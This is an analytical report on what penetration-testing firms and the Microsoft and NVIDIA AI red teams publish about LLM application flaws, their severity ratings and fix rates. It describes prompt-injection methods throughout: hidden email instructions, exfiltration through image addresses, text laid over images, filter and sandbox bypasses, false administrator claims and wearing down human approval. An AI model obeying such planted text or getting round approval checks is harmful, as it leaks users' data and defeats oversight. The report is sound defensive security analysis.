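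In the 2026 press release, Gunter Ollmann, Cobalt's technology chief, attributes the low fix rate largely to problems inside the models, which customers often can't fix themselves. A year earlier he told SC Media that users depend entirely on the supplier to correct a model and then have to replace the whole model or package. This must be true of some findings, but in the same interview he said that many of the findings involved older kinds of application flaws and missing checks on input and output. Those problems are in the client's own code. Clients can also limit the damage from a flawed model by blocking its access to data, as Ollmann advises.

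Unclear ownership would affect conventional and model-specific flaws alike, which fits the 2025 figures better. Benny Lakunishok, head of the security company Zero Networks, told CSO Online that AI projects typically involve engineering, security, legal, procurement and business teams, and that this slows repairs. SecurityCareers.help says that web and API findings have high fix rates partly because the product team that orders the test is often the one that makes the repairs. If a company's security department orders the LLM test instead, it has to persuade developers in another department to act on the results.

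Lack of skill could have the same effect. Furtuna says that developers know the standard repair for an SQL injection but often have none for a prompt injection, so they put off the repair even when the severity is clear. William Wright, who runs the testing firm Closed Door Security, thinks that people without technical knowledge build many of these systems and then have to repair them. That would explain unrepaired SQL injections as well. Skills should also improve with experience, which fits the higher rate in 2026. Developers who don't know how to repair a flaw are unlikely to consider it easy, and in Cobalt's 2025 data on why findings get resolved, ease of repair was the second most common answer (21%), after how critical the finding was (36%).

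These accounts of ownership and skill come from practitioners' experience, and no one has published data to test them. Cobalt could test several of the explanations by publishing separate fix rates for prompt injection, SQL injection and other flaws found in its LLM tests. If clients fixed SQL injection much less often in LLM tests than in web tests, their teams would be the more likely cause, whereas similar rates would suggest that the problem lies mainly with the models.

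### What managers believe about their speed of repair

Cobalt compares its fix rates with surveys in which managers sound more optimistic. *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, Cobalt's press release for the 2025 edition, reports that 81% of security leaders were confident in their firm's security, although 31% of serious findings remained unresolved. Cobalt calls this overconfidence. But unresolved findings are concentrated in a minority of organisations. According to SecurityCareers.help, more than half resolved at least 90% of their serious findings, while 15% resolved 10% or less. Many of the confident leaders may therefore have had good reason for confidence, at least about repairs.

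The evidence on speed is less favourable to managers. Three-quarters of organisations in the 2025 survey aimed to fix serious findings within 14 days, but even for the serious findings that clients did resolve, the median time in 2024 was 37 days. That is about 2.6 times the two-week target, not five times, as Cobalt's download page says. The "five times" applies to the 67 days for findings of every severity.

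Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* says the median organisation takes 39 days to fix high-risk findings, while targets are often set at seven days. In its survey, 57% of executives and 15% of practitioners believed that their organisation consistently met its deadlines, and 37% of executives and 77% of practitioners said deadlines were a struggle. The test records support the practitioners' view, since an organisation that takes 39 days can't be meeting a seven-day target. The comparison is loose, though, because Cobalt doesn't match survey answers to the test records of the same organisations.

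These deadline figures cover security findings in general. The share of respondents who felt well equipped to deal with AI's security implications fell from 64% in 2025 to 51% in 2026, while the LLM fix rate rose from 21% to 38%. Respondents may have been judging how fast their companies were adding AI features, and few probably knew what share of their LLM findings had been resolved.

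## What other testing firms publish, and what they have to sell

Few testing firms other than Cobalt publish totals from LLM tests. BreachLock's *Penetration Testing Intelligence Report* (2026) and a CyberCX (2026) press release for the firm's annual Hack Report each give one figure for severity. The risk consultancy Kroll has published a figure for how often its testers find prompt injection. Other totals may exist in reports that firms share only with clients or registered readers.

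BreachLock and CyberCX, like Cobalt, report worse results for LLM tests than for their average test or their web tests. The size of the gap varies from about 2 times to about 13, mostly because the firms measure different things. Only Cobalt publishes a fix rate for LLM findings. All these firms sell LLM tests, and their marketing sometimes exaggerates the results, but there is no direct evidence that they inflate severity ratings.

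### How severe the findings are

BreachLock runs penetration tests through an online platform, as Cobalt does. CyberCX is a security company in Australia and New Zealand that belongs to the consulting group Accenture. Its term "severe" covers critical and high findings, as "serious" has so far in this report.

| Firm | Tests of all kinds | Severity in LLM or AI tests | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
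| Cobalt | Over 16,500 in five years | 32% of findings serious | 12% across all tests |
| BreachLock | 4,970 in 12 months | 12.7% of findings serious | About 1% across all tests |
| CyberCX | Over 7,500 in 2023–2025 | 50% of tests had a serious finding | 26% of web tests |

The 1% is an estimate from other figures in BreachLock's report. BreachLock's tests produced 531,770 findings, or about 107 per test, and it reports an average of about one critical or high finding per test. On that basis, a finding from an LLM test was about 13 times as likely to be serious as a finding from the average test.

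Much of this gap probably comes from the large number of minor findings in the other tests. Over half of BreachLock's findings are cryptographic failures, such as expired certificates. A test of one large office network can produce many of these, but a chatbot has few certificates to check. If the average LLM test produced only eight findings, about one would be serious, the same as in BreachLock's average test.

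BreachLock's 12.7% and Cobalt's 32% nominally measure the same thing, but the lower figure doesn't mean that BreachLock's clients have safer applications, because the result depends heavily on whether a firm counts informational findings. Among BreachLock's manufacturing clients, 9% of findings are critical when informational ones are excluded, but BreachLock also gives a critical rate of 0.59%, which presumably includes them. The 12.7% probably includes them too, because BreachLock calls it the highest share for any kind of test. That could hardly be true if they were excluded, since its industry charts show serious shares of 23% to 33%.

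CyberCX avoids this problem by measuring the share of tests with at least one severe finding. A tester who adds 50 certificate warnings to a report lowers the share of findings that are serious but doesn't change whether the report contains a serious finding. Internal networks look much worse than web applications on CyberCX's measure, but better on the share of findings that are critical. According to a third-party summary of the *CyberCX 2026 Hack Report* (2026), 71% of internal network tests had at least one severe finding, nearly three times the rate for web tests. In BreachLock's data, 0.04% of findings from internal networks are critical, compared with 0.10% for web applications.

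CyberCX provides better evidence than Cobalt or BreachLock that LLM tests find severe flaws more often than web tests. In its data, they did so about 1.9 times as often. But CyberCX counts a test with one severe finding the same as a test with ten, and it doesn't adjust for scope. A test that covers a chatbot, its document store and its tools gives testers more places to find a severe flaw than a test of a small website.

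Neither firm says how many LLM tests it ran. The smallest slice in BreachLock's chart of test types is 2%, which is probably the new AI category and would mean about 100 tests. BreachLock's chief executive, Seemant Sehgal, warns that the sample "is early". If CyberCX had run ten AI tests and their true rate of severe findings was 26%, the same as for web tests, at least half would still have had a severe finding about 9% of the time. With 30 tests, the chance falls below 1%. CyberCX says that customers now ask about AI testing daily, so chance probably doesn't explain the higher rate in its AI tests.

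The share of findings rated serious can differ more between firms than between LLM tests and other tests. Synack (2026), which sells continuous security testing, rated 37% of the vulnerabilities it found in 2025 as critical or high, across all kinds of target. That is three times Cobalt's share for all tests and higher than Cobalt's share for LLM tests. Synack describes the more than 11,000 vulnerabilities it counted as exploitable, so it probably leaves out most of the minor findings that other firms record. Comparing Synack's average with Cobalt's LLM figure would therefore wrongly suggest that ordinary systems are more dangerous than LLM applications.

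### Which flaws testers find

Prompt injection is the most common LLM finding in BreachLock's data, as it is in Cobalt's for 2026. BreachLock puts it at 28%, but describes this as a share of findings in some places and a share of applications in others. It must be a share of findings, because the ten categories in the chart add up to exactly 100%. Shares of applications would add up to at least 200%, since BreachLock reports that every application had flaws in several categories. A separate list in the same report adds up to 231% and shows prompt injection in 42% of applications.

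Kroll's testers found prompt injection much more often than BreachLock's. Kroll's *AI Security Testing*, a webinar on eight months of LLM tests, reports it in 92% of the assessments that had LLM findings, and more than one case in 38%. BreachLock's 42% has the same basis, since every application in its data had LLM findings. The difference may come from labelling. BreachLock files some role-play attacks, in which the tester gets the model to act a part, under misinformation, whereas another firm might call them prompt injection. Kroll's tests are also older, and developers may have improved their defences since.

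BreachLock's chart doesn't show how many of the flaws were conventional, because all ten categories come from OWASP's list for LLM applications. Its descriptions show that testers put conventional flaws into these categories too, with broken access control under sensitive information disclosure, stored cross-site scripting under improper output handling, and missing browser security headers under misinformation. Improper output handling and prompt injection were each found in 42% of applications. Missing headers are a typical minor web finding, so BreachLock's LLM tests record at least some of the routine flaws that Cobalt's may leave out. This could be another reason why a smaller share of BreachLock's findings are serious.

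CyberCX lists seven types of AI flaw without saying how common each is. One is relying on the model to check access. In some applications, the text given to the model stated who the user was and what they could see, and testers could overwrite this with a prompt. In the invented shop, the developers would make this mistake if they told the chatbot the customer's account number and relied on it to refuse requests for anyone else's orders. Web developers have long made a similar mistake by keeping permissions in a part of the web page that the user can edit.

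The list also includes offensive output and biased answers. If CyberCX's testers ever rate these as severe, they account for part of the gap with web tests. CyberCX also lists a rise in authentication flaws involving the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Kroll also describes authentication around MCP as a common source of errors.

### Case reports and services without totals

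Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts the number of assessments with generative AI components at over 100 in 2025 alone. It gives no totals from them, only that testers "frequently" found prompt injection. Instead, it describes work for five clients:

- A retailer's refund system read photos of receipts and sent doubtful claims to staff. By laying text over an invoice image, testers got the system to approve a refund immediately.
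- An online pharmacy's chatbot had a filter in front of the model to block attacks. Testers got past it and made the bot give inaccurate information about medicines.
- A health insurance app generated personal guidance for its users. Testers could get malicious code into this guidance, which an attacker might use to steal health data.
- A telephone agent could see customers' transactions and reset their passwords. Kroll explains what a successful prompt injection could do there, but does not report that testers achieved one.
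- A retailer was still building its chatbot, and Kroll was advising on its safeguards.

As in Cobalt's case studies, the possible harm depends on what the application can do, such as pay money or change a password. The insurance app's flaw is also close to ordinary cross-site scripting, but delivered through the model. These cases can't be used to estimate the share of findings that are serious or the share that get fixed, because Kroll chose them from a much larger number and gives no severity ratings, and two of the five involve no confirmed attack.

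Several other firms sell LLM tests but don't publish comparable results. Synack's *2026 State of Vulnerabilities Report* (2026) advertises 120% growth in AI and LLM "missions", which measures demand for testing. Astra Security's *State of Continuous Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) draws on 6.8 million findings from more than 150,000 scans and about 8,000 penetration tests, so its overall totals can't be compared with records of penetration tests alone.

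NetSPI's *AI/ML Penetration Testing* (2024) and HackerOne's *From Guardrails to Proof* advertise services. According to IT Brief New Zealand, HackerOne's service checks whether a prompt injection can expose real data or misuse a connected tool, rather than stopping at a reply that looks unsafe. If HackerOne later published totals that counted only attacks that pass this check, it would report fewer prompt injections than a firm that counts every unsafe reply, and a larger share of them would be serious.

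### How much clients fix

BreachLock reports that clients have resolved 4.3% of all findings and 5.3% of critical ones, but gives no separate rate for LLM tests. Cobalt's rate for all findings is 52%, about 12 times as high. The most likely explanation is that many of BreachLock's clients fix flaws without updating the firm's records, since the two firms' clients are unlikely to differ that much in how they treat security flaws. Unreplaced expired certificates might explain the low overall rate, but not the low rate for critical findings. BreachLock's data cover only 12 months, so its clients have had less time to fix flaws, but Cobalt's clients resolve half of their serious findings within 104 days.

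In CyberCX's *Your top questions answered about the 2026 Hack Report* (2026), Liam O'Shannessy, one of the firm's testing directors, says that organisations are getting better at acting on critical findings. But CyberCX gives no fix rate, so there is nothing to check Cobalt's 38% fix rate for serious LLM findings against.

### What the firms sell and which figures they put first

| Firm | What it sells | Prominent AI figure | Missing from its public figures |
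|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | Tests through a platform | 32% of LLM findings are high-risk | Number of LLM tests and serious findings per test |
| BreachLock | Tests and attack simulation through a platform | 100% of AI applications had a flaw on OWASP's list | Number of AI tests and their fix rate |
| CyberCX | Testing and security consulting | Half of AI tests had a severe finding | Number of AI tests and their fix rate |
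| Kroll | Testing and advice on safeguards | 92% of assessments found prompt injection | Share of prompt injections rated high |
| Synack | Continuous testing | AI and LLM missions grew 120% | Severity of AI findings |

The firms often follow their figures with advice to buy what they sell. BreachLock tells companies not to put any AI agent into production without a dedicated AI penetration test, and ends its report by inviting readers to schedule a demonstration. CyberCX has a banner for the Hack Report at the top of its sales page, *Artificial Intelligence Penetration Testing*.

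Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report* (2026) recommends treating LLM testing as a separate discipline and warns that folding it into web or API testing "misses the attack surface entirely". This is partly right, since a web tester with a standard checklist would probably never plant instructions in a support ticket. But "entirely" is too strong, because the most common flaw in Cobalt's own 2024 LLM tests was SQL injection, which ordinary web tests have looked for for decades.

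### Choosing, framing and rating

A firm that wants to sell LLM tests could publish only the results that help sales, describe its results misleadingly, or rate findings as more serious than they are. The evidence is strongest for misleading descriptions, because readers can compare different versions of the same figure.

According to Kroll's webinar page, prompt injection appeared in 92% of the assessments that had LLM findings. Kroll's sales page applies the same figure to "all our AI security testing", and another Kroll article also applies it to all tests. If, for illustration, only half of the assessments had LLM findings, prompt injection would have appeared in 46% of all assessments. The sales page adds that 80% of prompt injections were "either high or medium risk", but combining the two levels hides how many were serious. In Cobalt's 2026 data, about a third of prompt injections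 were serious.

BreachLock's 100% also sounds worse than it is. It counts flaws of any severity, and OWASP's list includes weaknesses such as missing limits on use. Penetration tests normally find something, and BreachLock's tests of all kinds average 107 findings. BreachLock compares the 100% with its overall average of about one critical or high finding per test, but these are different measures. The AI applications it tested could all have had some flaw while only half had a serious one, as in CyberCX's tests.

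Articles that repeat these figures often leave out the qualifications. BreachLock's report gives both the 12.7% and the warning about the early sample. BreachLock's blog post about the report, *Security by the Numbers* (2026), omits both and starts its AI section with the 100%. A day later, Lagonsin's *BreachLock report flags AI, cloud & web logic risks* (2026) listed AI applications first among the main areas of exposure, although they probably made up about 2% of the tests. Shadow AI Watch (2026), a news site, cited CyberCX's result as showing that companies deploy AI systems with twice the severe vulnerability rate of web applications. CyberCX had counted tests that produced a severe finding, and companies often commission tests to fix such flaws before deployment.

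Cobalt's 4.5 figure changed in a similar way. According to the Cyentia Institute, organisations with a planned security testing programme are 4.5 times as likely as others to resolve critical findings within three days. Cobalt's page for the Pulse report describes organisations "remediating critical AI findings 4.5x faster than their peers". The institute's summary doesn't limit the figure to AI findings, and a group that is 4.5 times as likely to meet a deadline isn't necessarily 4.5 times faster. For example, if one group completed 45% of its repairs within three days and another completed 10%, their typical repair times could still be close.

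Some of these mistakes are probably just careless. BreachLock's blog post says that 28% of applications had prompt injection, which is lower than the 42% in the report's own list. But most of the mistakes make the problem look larger. CyberCX, for example, rounds 29% up to "one in three" when describing how many of its tests of all kinds had a severe finding.

There is less evidence on how firms choose what to publish. Cobalt and BreachLock run their tests through their own platforms, so they must know how many LLM tests they carried out, but they did not publish the number. Kroll gave a percentage for prompt injection after eight months of testing, but used only the word "frequently" in 2026, when it had many more tests to count. The firms may have left these numbers out because the figures would weaken their message, or because they thought few readers would care.

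Selection could also happen between firms. If ten firms each tested a few LLM applications and only the three with the most alarming results published them, the published figures would show a gap even if there was none on average. Nobody can rule this out without the unpublished records. However, firms do publish figures that don't obviously help them. CyberCX reported that the share of its tests with a severe finding fell from 33.5% in 2023 to 29.0% in 2025. AI tests also rank only seventh of 23 services in its table, behind tests of desktop software (58%) and of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts on company networks (78%).

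Inflated ratings would do the most damage because readers couldn't detect them in the totals. But they would make LLM tests stand out this much only if testers overrated LLM findings much more than others. Cobalt's percentages suggest that its 2026 data contain 129 serious findings out of 402. If so, testers would have had to overrate about 81 of the 129 to turn a true share of 12% into 32%. For CyberCX's AI tests to be no worse than its web tests, nearly half of the AI tests with a reported severe finding would have to contain none if rated fairly.

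Deliberate inflation on that scale seems unlikely. Unintentional overrating is more plausible, because testers have much less experience judging prompt injection than SQL injection. No published study appears to have measured either, but a firm could do so by removing the ratings from a random sample of LLM and web findings and asking outside testers to rate them again.

### Reasons to take the figures seriously

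Despite their commercial interest, these firms have evidence hard to get elsewhere. They attack applications at hundreds of companies, including internal tools outsiders never see, while the security teams at Microsoft and NVIDIA mainly work on their own companies' systems.

People at the firms also sometimes speak against their own commercial interest. When a customer asked O'Shannessy whether more penetration tests were the answer to the growing number of vulnerabilities, he said he would love to say yes, but companies needed a broader approach. In Synack's *The 2026 State of Vulnerabilities* (2026), a member of the red team that attacks clients' systems for the firm calls the annual report "a directional signal, not an exhaustive inventory". Synack still benefits from this caveat, because the passage then mentions that 68% of a typical company's systems go untested.

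Clients provide some check on the ratings. Their developers have to deal with the results, so they have good reason to object if a tester rates a harmless trick as critical. But none of these firms reports how often clients dispute a rating or testers change one. Some clients may welcome a high rating, because a security manager who wants money for repairs can make a better case with a critical finding than with a medium one.

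Outside analysts provide another check on a firm's figures. The Cyentia Institute, for example, checks Cobalt's arithmetic but not its ratings. BreachLock has contributed data to Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* for three years, so outside researchers have worked with its records, but they may not have checked its AI figures.

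## What Microsoft's and NVIDIA's internal red teams report

Microsoft and NVIDIA each have an AI red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses. Neither team sells tests, so they have less reason than the commercial firms to make LLM applications look dangerous. They still describe many of the same flaws as those firms, and the ones NVIDIA considers most significant combine prompt injection with mistakes that security testers have known about for decades. But neither team publishes counts of its findings, so readers can't use their reports to check whether LLM findings are more severe than others or get fixed less often.

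### What Microsoft tests

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations, roughly what testing firms call engagements, between 2021 and October 2024. They covered over 100 Microsoft products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots, Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. About a quarter were therefore models on their own, without the databases, tools and web pages that make up the rest of an LLM application.

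For each attack, the team records the system, the actor, the techniques, the weakness and the impact, but the scheme does not include a severity rating. In one example, a scammer hides a prompt injection in an email so that the recipient's AI assistant adds a malicious link to its summary. The scammer is the actor, the weakness is the model's difficulty in telling instructions from data, and the impact depends on the link, which might install malware or steal data.

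The actor can also be an ordinary user with no bad intentions, because the team looks for safety problems as well as security problems. Four of the paper's five case studies concern harmful output or uses of a model rather than a break-in. In one, a model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on an image. By contrast, Rich Harang, a security architect at NVIDIA, says in his conference talk *Practical LLM Security* (2024) that getting a model to disobey its rules is not by itself a security issue. Any totals from the two teams would therefore probably count different things.

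Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that LLMs amplify existing security risks and add new ones. They say many discussions of AI security overlook the existing risks, such as outdated components, passwords in source code, poor error handling and unchecked input. They also recommend attacking the whole system. In one operation, the testers used prompt injections in a language with little training data to learn the names of internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, ran the script and extracted private user data. Testing the model alone would have missed the functions, and a tester who ignored the model might not have found a way to reach them.

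### A conventional flaw in a video application

The remaining case study is a server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. The target application used generative AI to process videos and ran an outdated version of FFmpeg, a free program for converting video and audio.

The testers scanned the services behind the application, then wrote and uploaded a malicious m3u8 file. An m3u8 file is a playlist of addresses for a video's segments, and a program that processes it normally fetches each one. If an address points to a machine inside the company's network, the request comes from the company's own server, so a firewall that blocks outsiders may let it through. The testers watched the application's responses for details of internal resources. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, an attacker could potentially have reached those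 resources and gained more privileges in the system.

None of these steps involves prompting a model. The same file would probably have worked against an ordinary video site with the same version of FFmpeg. The developers also used a conventional fix, updating FFmpeg and moving it to an isolated environment without access to network resources. A tester could check the fix by uploading the file again, and the isolation would limit the damage if someone later found another flaw in FFmpeg.

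A testing firm would count this as a finding from an LLM test. If it was serious, it would raise the share of LLM application findings rated serious, even though the model played no part. The team chose the case to illustrate the point, so it can't show how often this happens.

### NVIDIA's most significant findings

By October 2025, NVIDIA's red team had assessed dozens of AI applications. *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* (2025) names three findings as the most significant. Each is partly a conventional security problem.

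| Finding | Conventional part | What the model adds | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application runs code written by the model | Running untrusted text as code | A prompt can determine what the code does | Permit only fixed functions, or isolate the code |
| Weak permissions on retrieved documents | Users can read or add documents they shouldn't | The model may obey instructions in a document | Correct the permissions and separate outside documents |
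| The application displays active content from the model | A browser loads content from an untrusted address | Planted text can make the model put private data in the address | Load images only from approved sites |

Code execution vulnerabilities usually come from convenience features that run code written by the model. For example, a user asks for a sales chart, the model writes Python code to draw it, and the application runs it. An attacker can use prompt injection to get malicious code onto the server. NVIDIA advises developers to treat the model's reply as a choice from a list of permitted functions. If the application must run new code, it should do so in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the system.

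Filtering the code is less reliable, as one of the team's cases shows. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes an internal analytics tool built on PandasAI, a library that turns questions about data into Python code. PandasAI blocked dangerous operations, but the testers reached them through other libraries that the trusted ones had loaded. NVIDIA reported this in June 2024, and the library's maintainers released a first fix in July. On November 20 they confirmed that the fix stopped the original attack, but five days later NVIDIA sent them a new version of the attack that got past it.

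A retest using only the original attack would have marked this finding as fixed. Retests can therefore mislead when developers block known attacks instead of removing what makes them possible, in ordinary code as well as in prompts. The maintainers later offered a sandbox, which addresses the cause, and an AI-based check, which NVIDIA thinks can still be bypassed.

Users of a RAG system may be able to read documents they shouldn't because someone set the original permissions wrongly, because the application copied the documents without their restrictions, or because a permission change hasn't yet reached the copy. An ordinary search engine with the same faults would expose the same files. Harang adds that people are bad at maintaining permissions and RAG systems are very good at search, so an assistant may bring up a confidential file that nobody would otherwise have noticed.

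Outsiders may also have too much freedom to add to the data an assistant searches. If it searches a person's email, anyone who can email that person can supply text to the model. This is harder to fix because reading incoming email may be the whole purpose of the product. NVIDIA suggests letting users exclude external messages or search only documents from their own organisation, which reduces the risk but makes the assistant somewhat less useful.

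Attackers can use active content, such as images and links, to get data out. Planted instructions can make the model add an image to its reply whose address points to the attacker's server and ends with the user's encoded conversation. When the browser loads the image, it sends the whole address to the attacker without the user clicking anything. The security researcher Johann Rehberger published this method in mid-2023. NVIDIA was still finding the flaw in 2025, although websites could restrict where images load from long before LLM applications existed.

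Harang's talk lists the team's earlier findings under familiar names, including SQL injection, SSRF and possible cross-site scripting. He summarizes them by saying, "The problems are the same, the attack surface is (somewhat) new". He also notes that RAG applications are over-represented because they are among the most common his team sees, so the prominence of document permissions partly reflects the kinds of systems NVIDIA tests.

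Developers can mostly fix the problems in all three of NVIDIA's main findings by changing their own code and settings, although limiting what outsiders can add may mean giving up a feature. If Cobalt's clients have similar flaws, problems inside the models explain less of the low fix rate than Cobalt's technology chief suggests.

### Newer findings on AI agents

Both teams have since turned to agents, which are applications in which a model carries out tasks in several steps using tools. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from July 2026, covers six months of assessments. The agents that the team could exploit typically had the same faults:

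- No control over who could use the agent, which was the most common fault.
- Tools that could run any code.
- No limits on outgoing network connections.
- Passwords and access keys that the agent could read.

All of these problems can occur in ordinary software. Several agents held individual employees' credentials but answered any authorised user of the internal network. But the usual advice isn't always enough. Developers commonly keep access keys in environment variables, which are settings that a program holds in memory. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when only the developer's own code runs in that environment, but an agent that can run commands can print the keys.

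The most common defence the team met was a system prompt telling the model to avoid risky actions, sometimes with a second model checking the first. The testers routinely defeated both, often just by saying that they were administrators or were debugging the system. Strict limits on network connections slowed the testers down and made their attacks less reliable, but they could sometimes still get an agent to reveal secrets in the chat.

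Microsoft's newer findings focus more on problems specific to agents. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories after a year of tests, including instructions hidden in what an agent sees on a screen and false claims of authority by one agent to another. Microsoft compares these false claims to the older "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with high privileges misuses them for someone who lacks them.

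Microsoft's testers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. They wore users down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. In several engagements, they used an outside input to achieve a high-impact result, such as stolen data, without any human action after the agent had started. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* also warns that developers get used to approving a coding agent's actions and stop reading them. Pentest-Tools.com's founder recommends human approval of consequential steps as a fix for prompt injection, but these problems make it less effective unless the application asks rarely and describes each action accurately.

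Microsoft was updating a list of failure modes particular to agents, which would leave out conventional flaws such as a missing login check, while NVIDIA was listing whatever had made its targets exploitable. The difference in emphasis therefore doesn't mean that Microsoft's agents have fewer conventional flaws than NVIDIA's.

### Missing totals, fix rates and web comparisons

Microsoft gives frequencies only in words. Its testers got past human approval at "very high frequency" and saw prompt injection through outside content at "high frequency". The prompt injection result fits Cobalt's and BreachLock's data, in which prompt injection is the most common LLM finding, but "high" could mean a third of engagements or nearly all of them. NVIDIA's term "most significant" combines how common a flaw is with how much damage it can do.

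Neither team gives the share of findings that were serious. Microsoft could probably calculate one. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) mentions a company scale for rating the severity of AI flaws. The red team should also have plenty of findings, since it ran more than 100 operations in 2025, more than in its first four years of testing generative AI products.

The two teams don't report fix rates either. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. A fix rate from an internal team might also mean something different from Cobalt's, because a testing firm can only advise its client to delay a release. NVIDIA's team tests systems before they reach production, and Harang's short-term answer to one code-execution flaw was to block the release.

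Neither Microsoft's nor NVIDIA's AI red team compares its results with tests of ordinary web applications. According to CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), Microsoft's AI red team and its traditional red team are separate organisations. A fair comparison at Microsoft would therefore need records from both teams, with severity rated the same way.

The products Microsoft's red team tests aren't typical of everything the company builds, because the team concentrates on new and high-impact technology, where a flaw is likely to do more harm than in a minor feature. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. If each red team operation in 2025 covered about as many products as in earlier years, the team tested roughly one product for every twenty reviewed, although the two periods only partly overlap. The team's findings also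 depend on what its staff know. Microsoft acknowledges in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that no single internal team has all the expertise needed, particularly in languages and specialist subjects, and announces a network of outside researchers.

### How the companies' reputations may shape the reports

Microsoft and NVIDIA also have a commercial interest, since they benefit when customers believe the companies find and fix problems. Bullwinkel and colleagues thank Microsoft's "thought leadership team" for making their paper possible, which suggests that the company also saw it as a way to build its reputation. *NVIDIA AI Red Team: An Introduction* lists damage to the company's reputation among the risks its team looks for.

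Neither fact shows that the teams hid anything, but a company is unlikely to publish a serious, unfixed flaw in a product it names. The two flaws described in most detail, in FFmpeg and PandasAI, were in other people's software. This may simply be because other users of a shared library need to know about its flaws, whereas nobody outside NVIDIA needs to know about a mistake in an internal tool that its developers fixed before launch. NVIDIA also uses its advice to promote its own products, including its OpenShell sandbox, though it names Docker and virtual machines as alternatives.

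NVIDIA states that attackers with enough time and skill can still subvert nearly all of the most advanced models. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that defences can reduce the risk of prompt injection but not eliminate it, and that developers must assume a model will reveal any private information it receives alongside untrusted text. The commercial testing firms give similar warnings, but these are more convincing from companies that sell AI and would rather reassure their customers.

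## One prompt injection, several severity ratings

Two competent testers can use the same severity scale correctly and still rate the same prompt injection low and high respectively. The rating depends on how easy the attack is, what it exposes and who could carry it out, and for prompt injection testers can often reasonably disagree on these points. Every figure for the share of LLM findings rated serious, including Cobalt's 32%, is based on such judgements.

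In a hypothetical example, a company's AI assistant answers employees' questions by searching their email and files. An attacker emails an employee a message with a hidden instruction to find a recent contract. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's email, the assistant follows the instruction and leaks the contract's text through an image address, a method that also appears in NVIDIA's findings.

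The tester sent the emails from a test account inside the company. A filter blocked most wordings, and the attack worked in three of 20 attempts, leaking a few lines of a contract each time. The table shows how two raters could score the flaw using four methods, given this evidence.

| Method | Higher rating | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 | 7.4 (high) | 2.6 (low) |
| CVSS 4.0 | 7.1 (high) | 2.1 (low) |
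| Cobalt's likelihood × impact | 20 (high) | 4 (low) |
| OWASP's AI scoring system | 8.5 (high) | 4.0 (medium) |

### Two readings under CVSS 3.1

The non-profit FIRST owns CVSS. The CVSS base score describes the qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and across users' systems. In version 3.1, the rater chooses a value for each of eight metrics, and a formula turns these values into a score. Scores from 4.0 are medium, from 7.0 high and from 9.0 critical.

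| Metric | What the rater decides | Higher rating | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Where the attacker can attack from | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low | High |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs first | None | Low |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether someone else has to take part | Required | Required |
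| Scope (S) | Whether the flaw affects resources beyond the vulnerable component's own | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much information leaks | High | Low |
| Integrity (I) | How much the attacker can alter | None | None |
| Availability (A) | How much the attacker can disrupt | None | None |

The raters agree that the attack comes over a network, that the employee has to ask for a summary, and that the attacker alters and disrupts nothing. They disagree on four metrics:

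- **Attack complexity.** The filter stopped 17 of 20 attempts, which one rater takes as a condition outside the attacker's control. The other points out that emails are free. If each has a 15% chance of success, 20 of them have a 96% chance of at least one success.
- **Privileges required.** The tester used an employee's account, so one rater assumes the attacker needs one too. The other assumes that an email from outside would work just as well, since the assistant reads those as well.
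- **Scope.** The flaw is in the assistant, but the contract was in a file store with its own permissions, so one rater says the scope has changed. The other sees a single product that showed the employee nothing the employee couldn't already open.
- **Confidentiality.** The tester got only a few lines. One rater scores that, and the other scores what an attacker could get by asking for more.

The formula adds an impact score to an exploitability score, which is 8.22 multiplied by a number for each of the first four metrics. For the higher rating, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or 2.84, and impact is 3.99. Because the scope has changed, the formula multiplies their sum by 1.08, and the result rounds up to 7.4. For the lower rating, exploitability is 1.18 and impact is 1.41, and their sum rounds up to 2.6.

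Disagreement on any one of the four metrics is enough to lower the finding from serious to medium. If the first rater changes only the attack complexity, the score falls from 7.4 to 6.1. Changing only the privileges gives 6.8, only the scope 6.5, and only the confidentiality 4.7.

Disagreements like these occur in practice. GCVE (2025) lists two CVSS 3.1 ratings for EchoLeak, a flaw of the same kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. Microsoft rated it 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, rated it 7.5 (high). Microsoft judged that the scope had changed and that the attacker could alter some data, and NVD disagreed on both.

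Both organisations chose "none" for user interaction. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) also reports that the attack needed no action by the customer. But the programmer Simon Willison writes in a blog post on EchoLeak (Willison, 2025) that attacks of this type steal the data when someone clicks a link. If NVD had decided that a user had to take part, it would have scored EchoLeak, one of the best-known prompt injections, at 6.5, which is a medium rating.

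### What CVSS 4.0 changes

Version 4.0 removes the scope metric. Raters instead score the damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately. They still have to decide where one system ends and the next begins, but no longer record the answer as a single yes or no.

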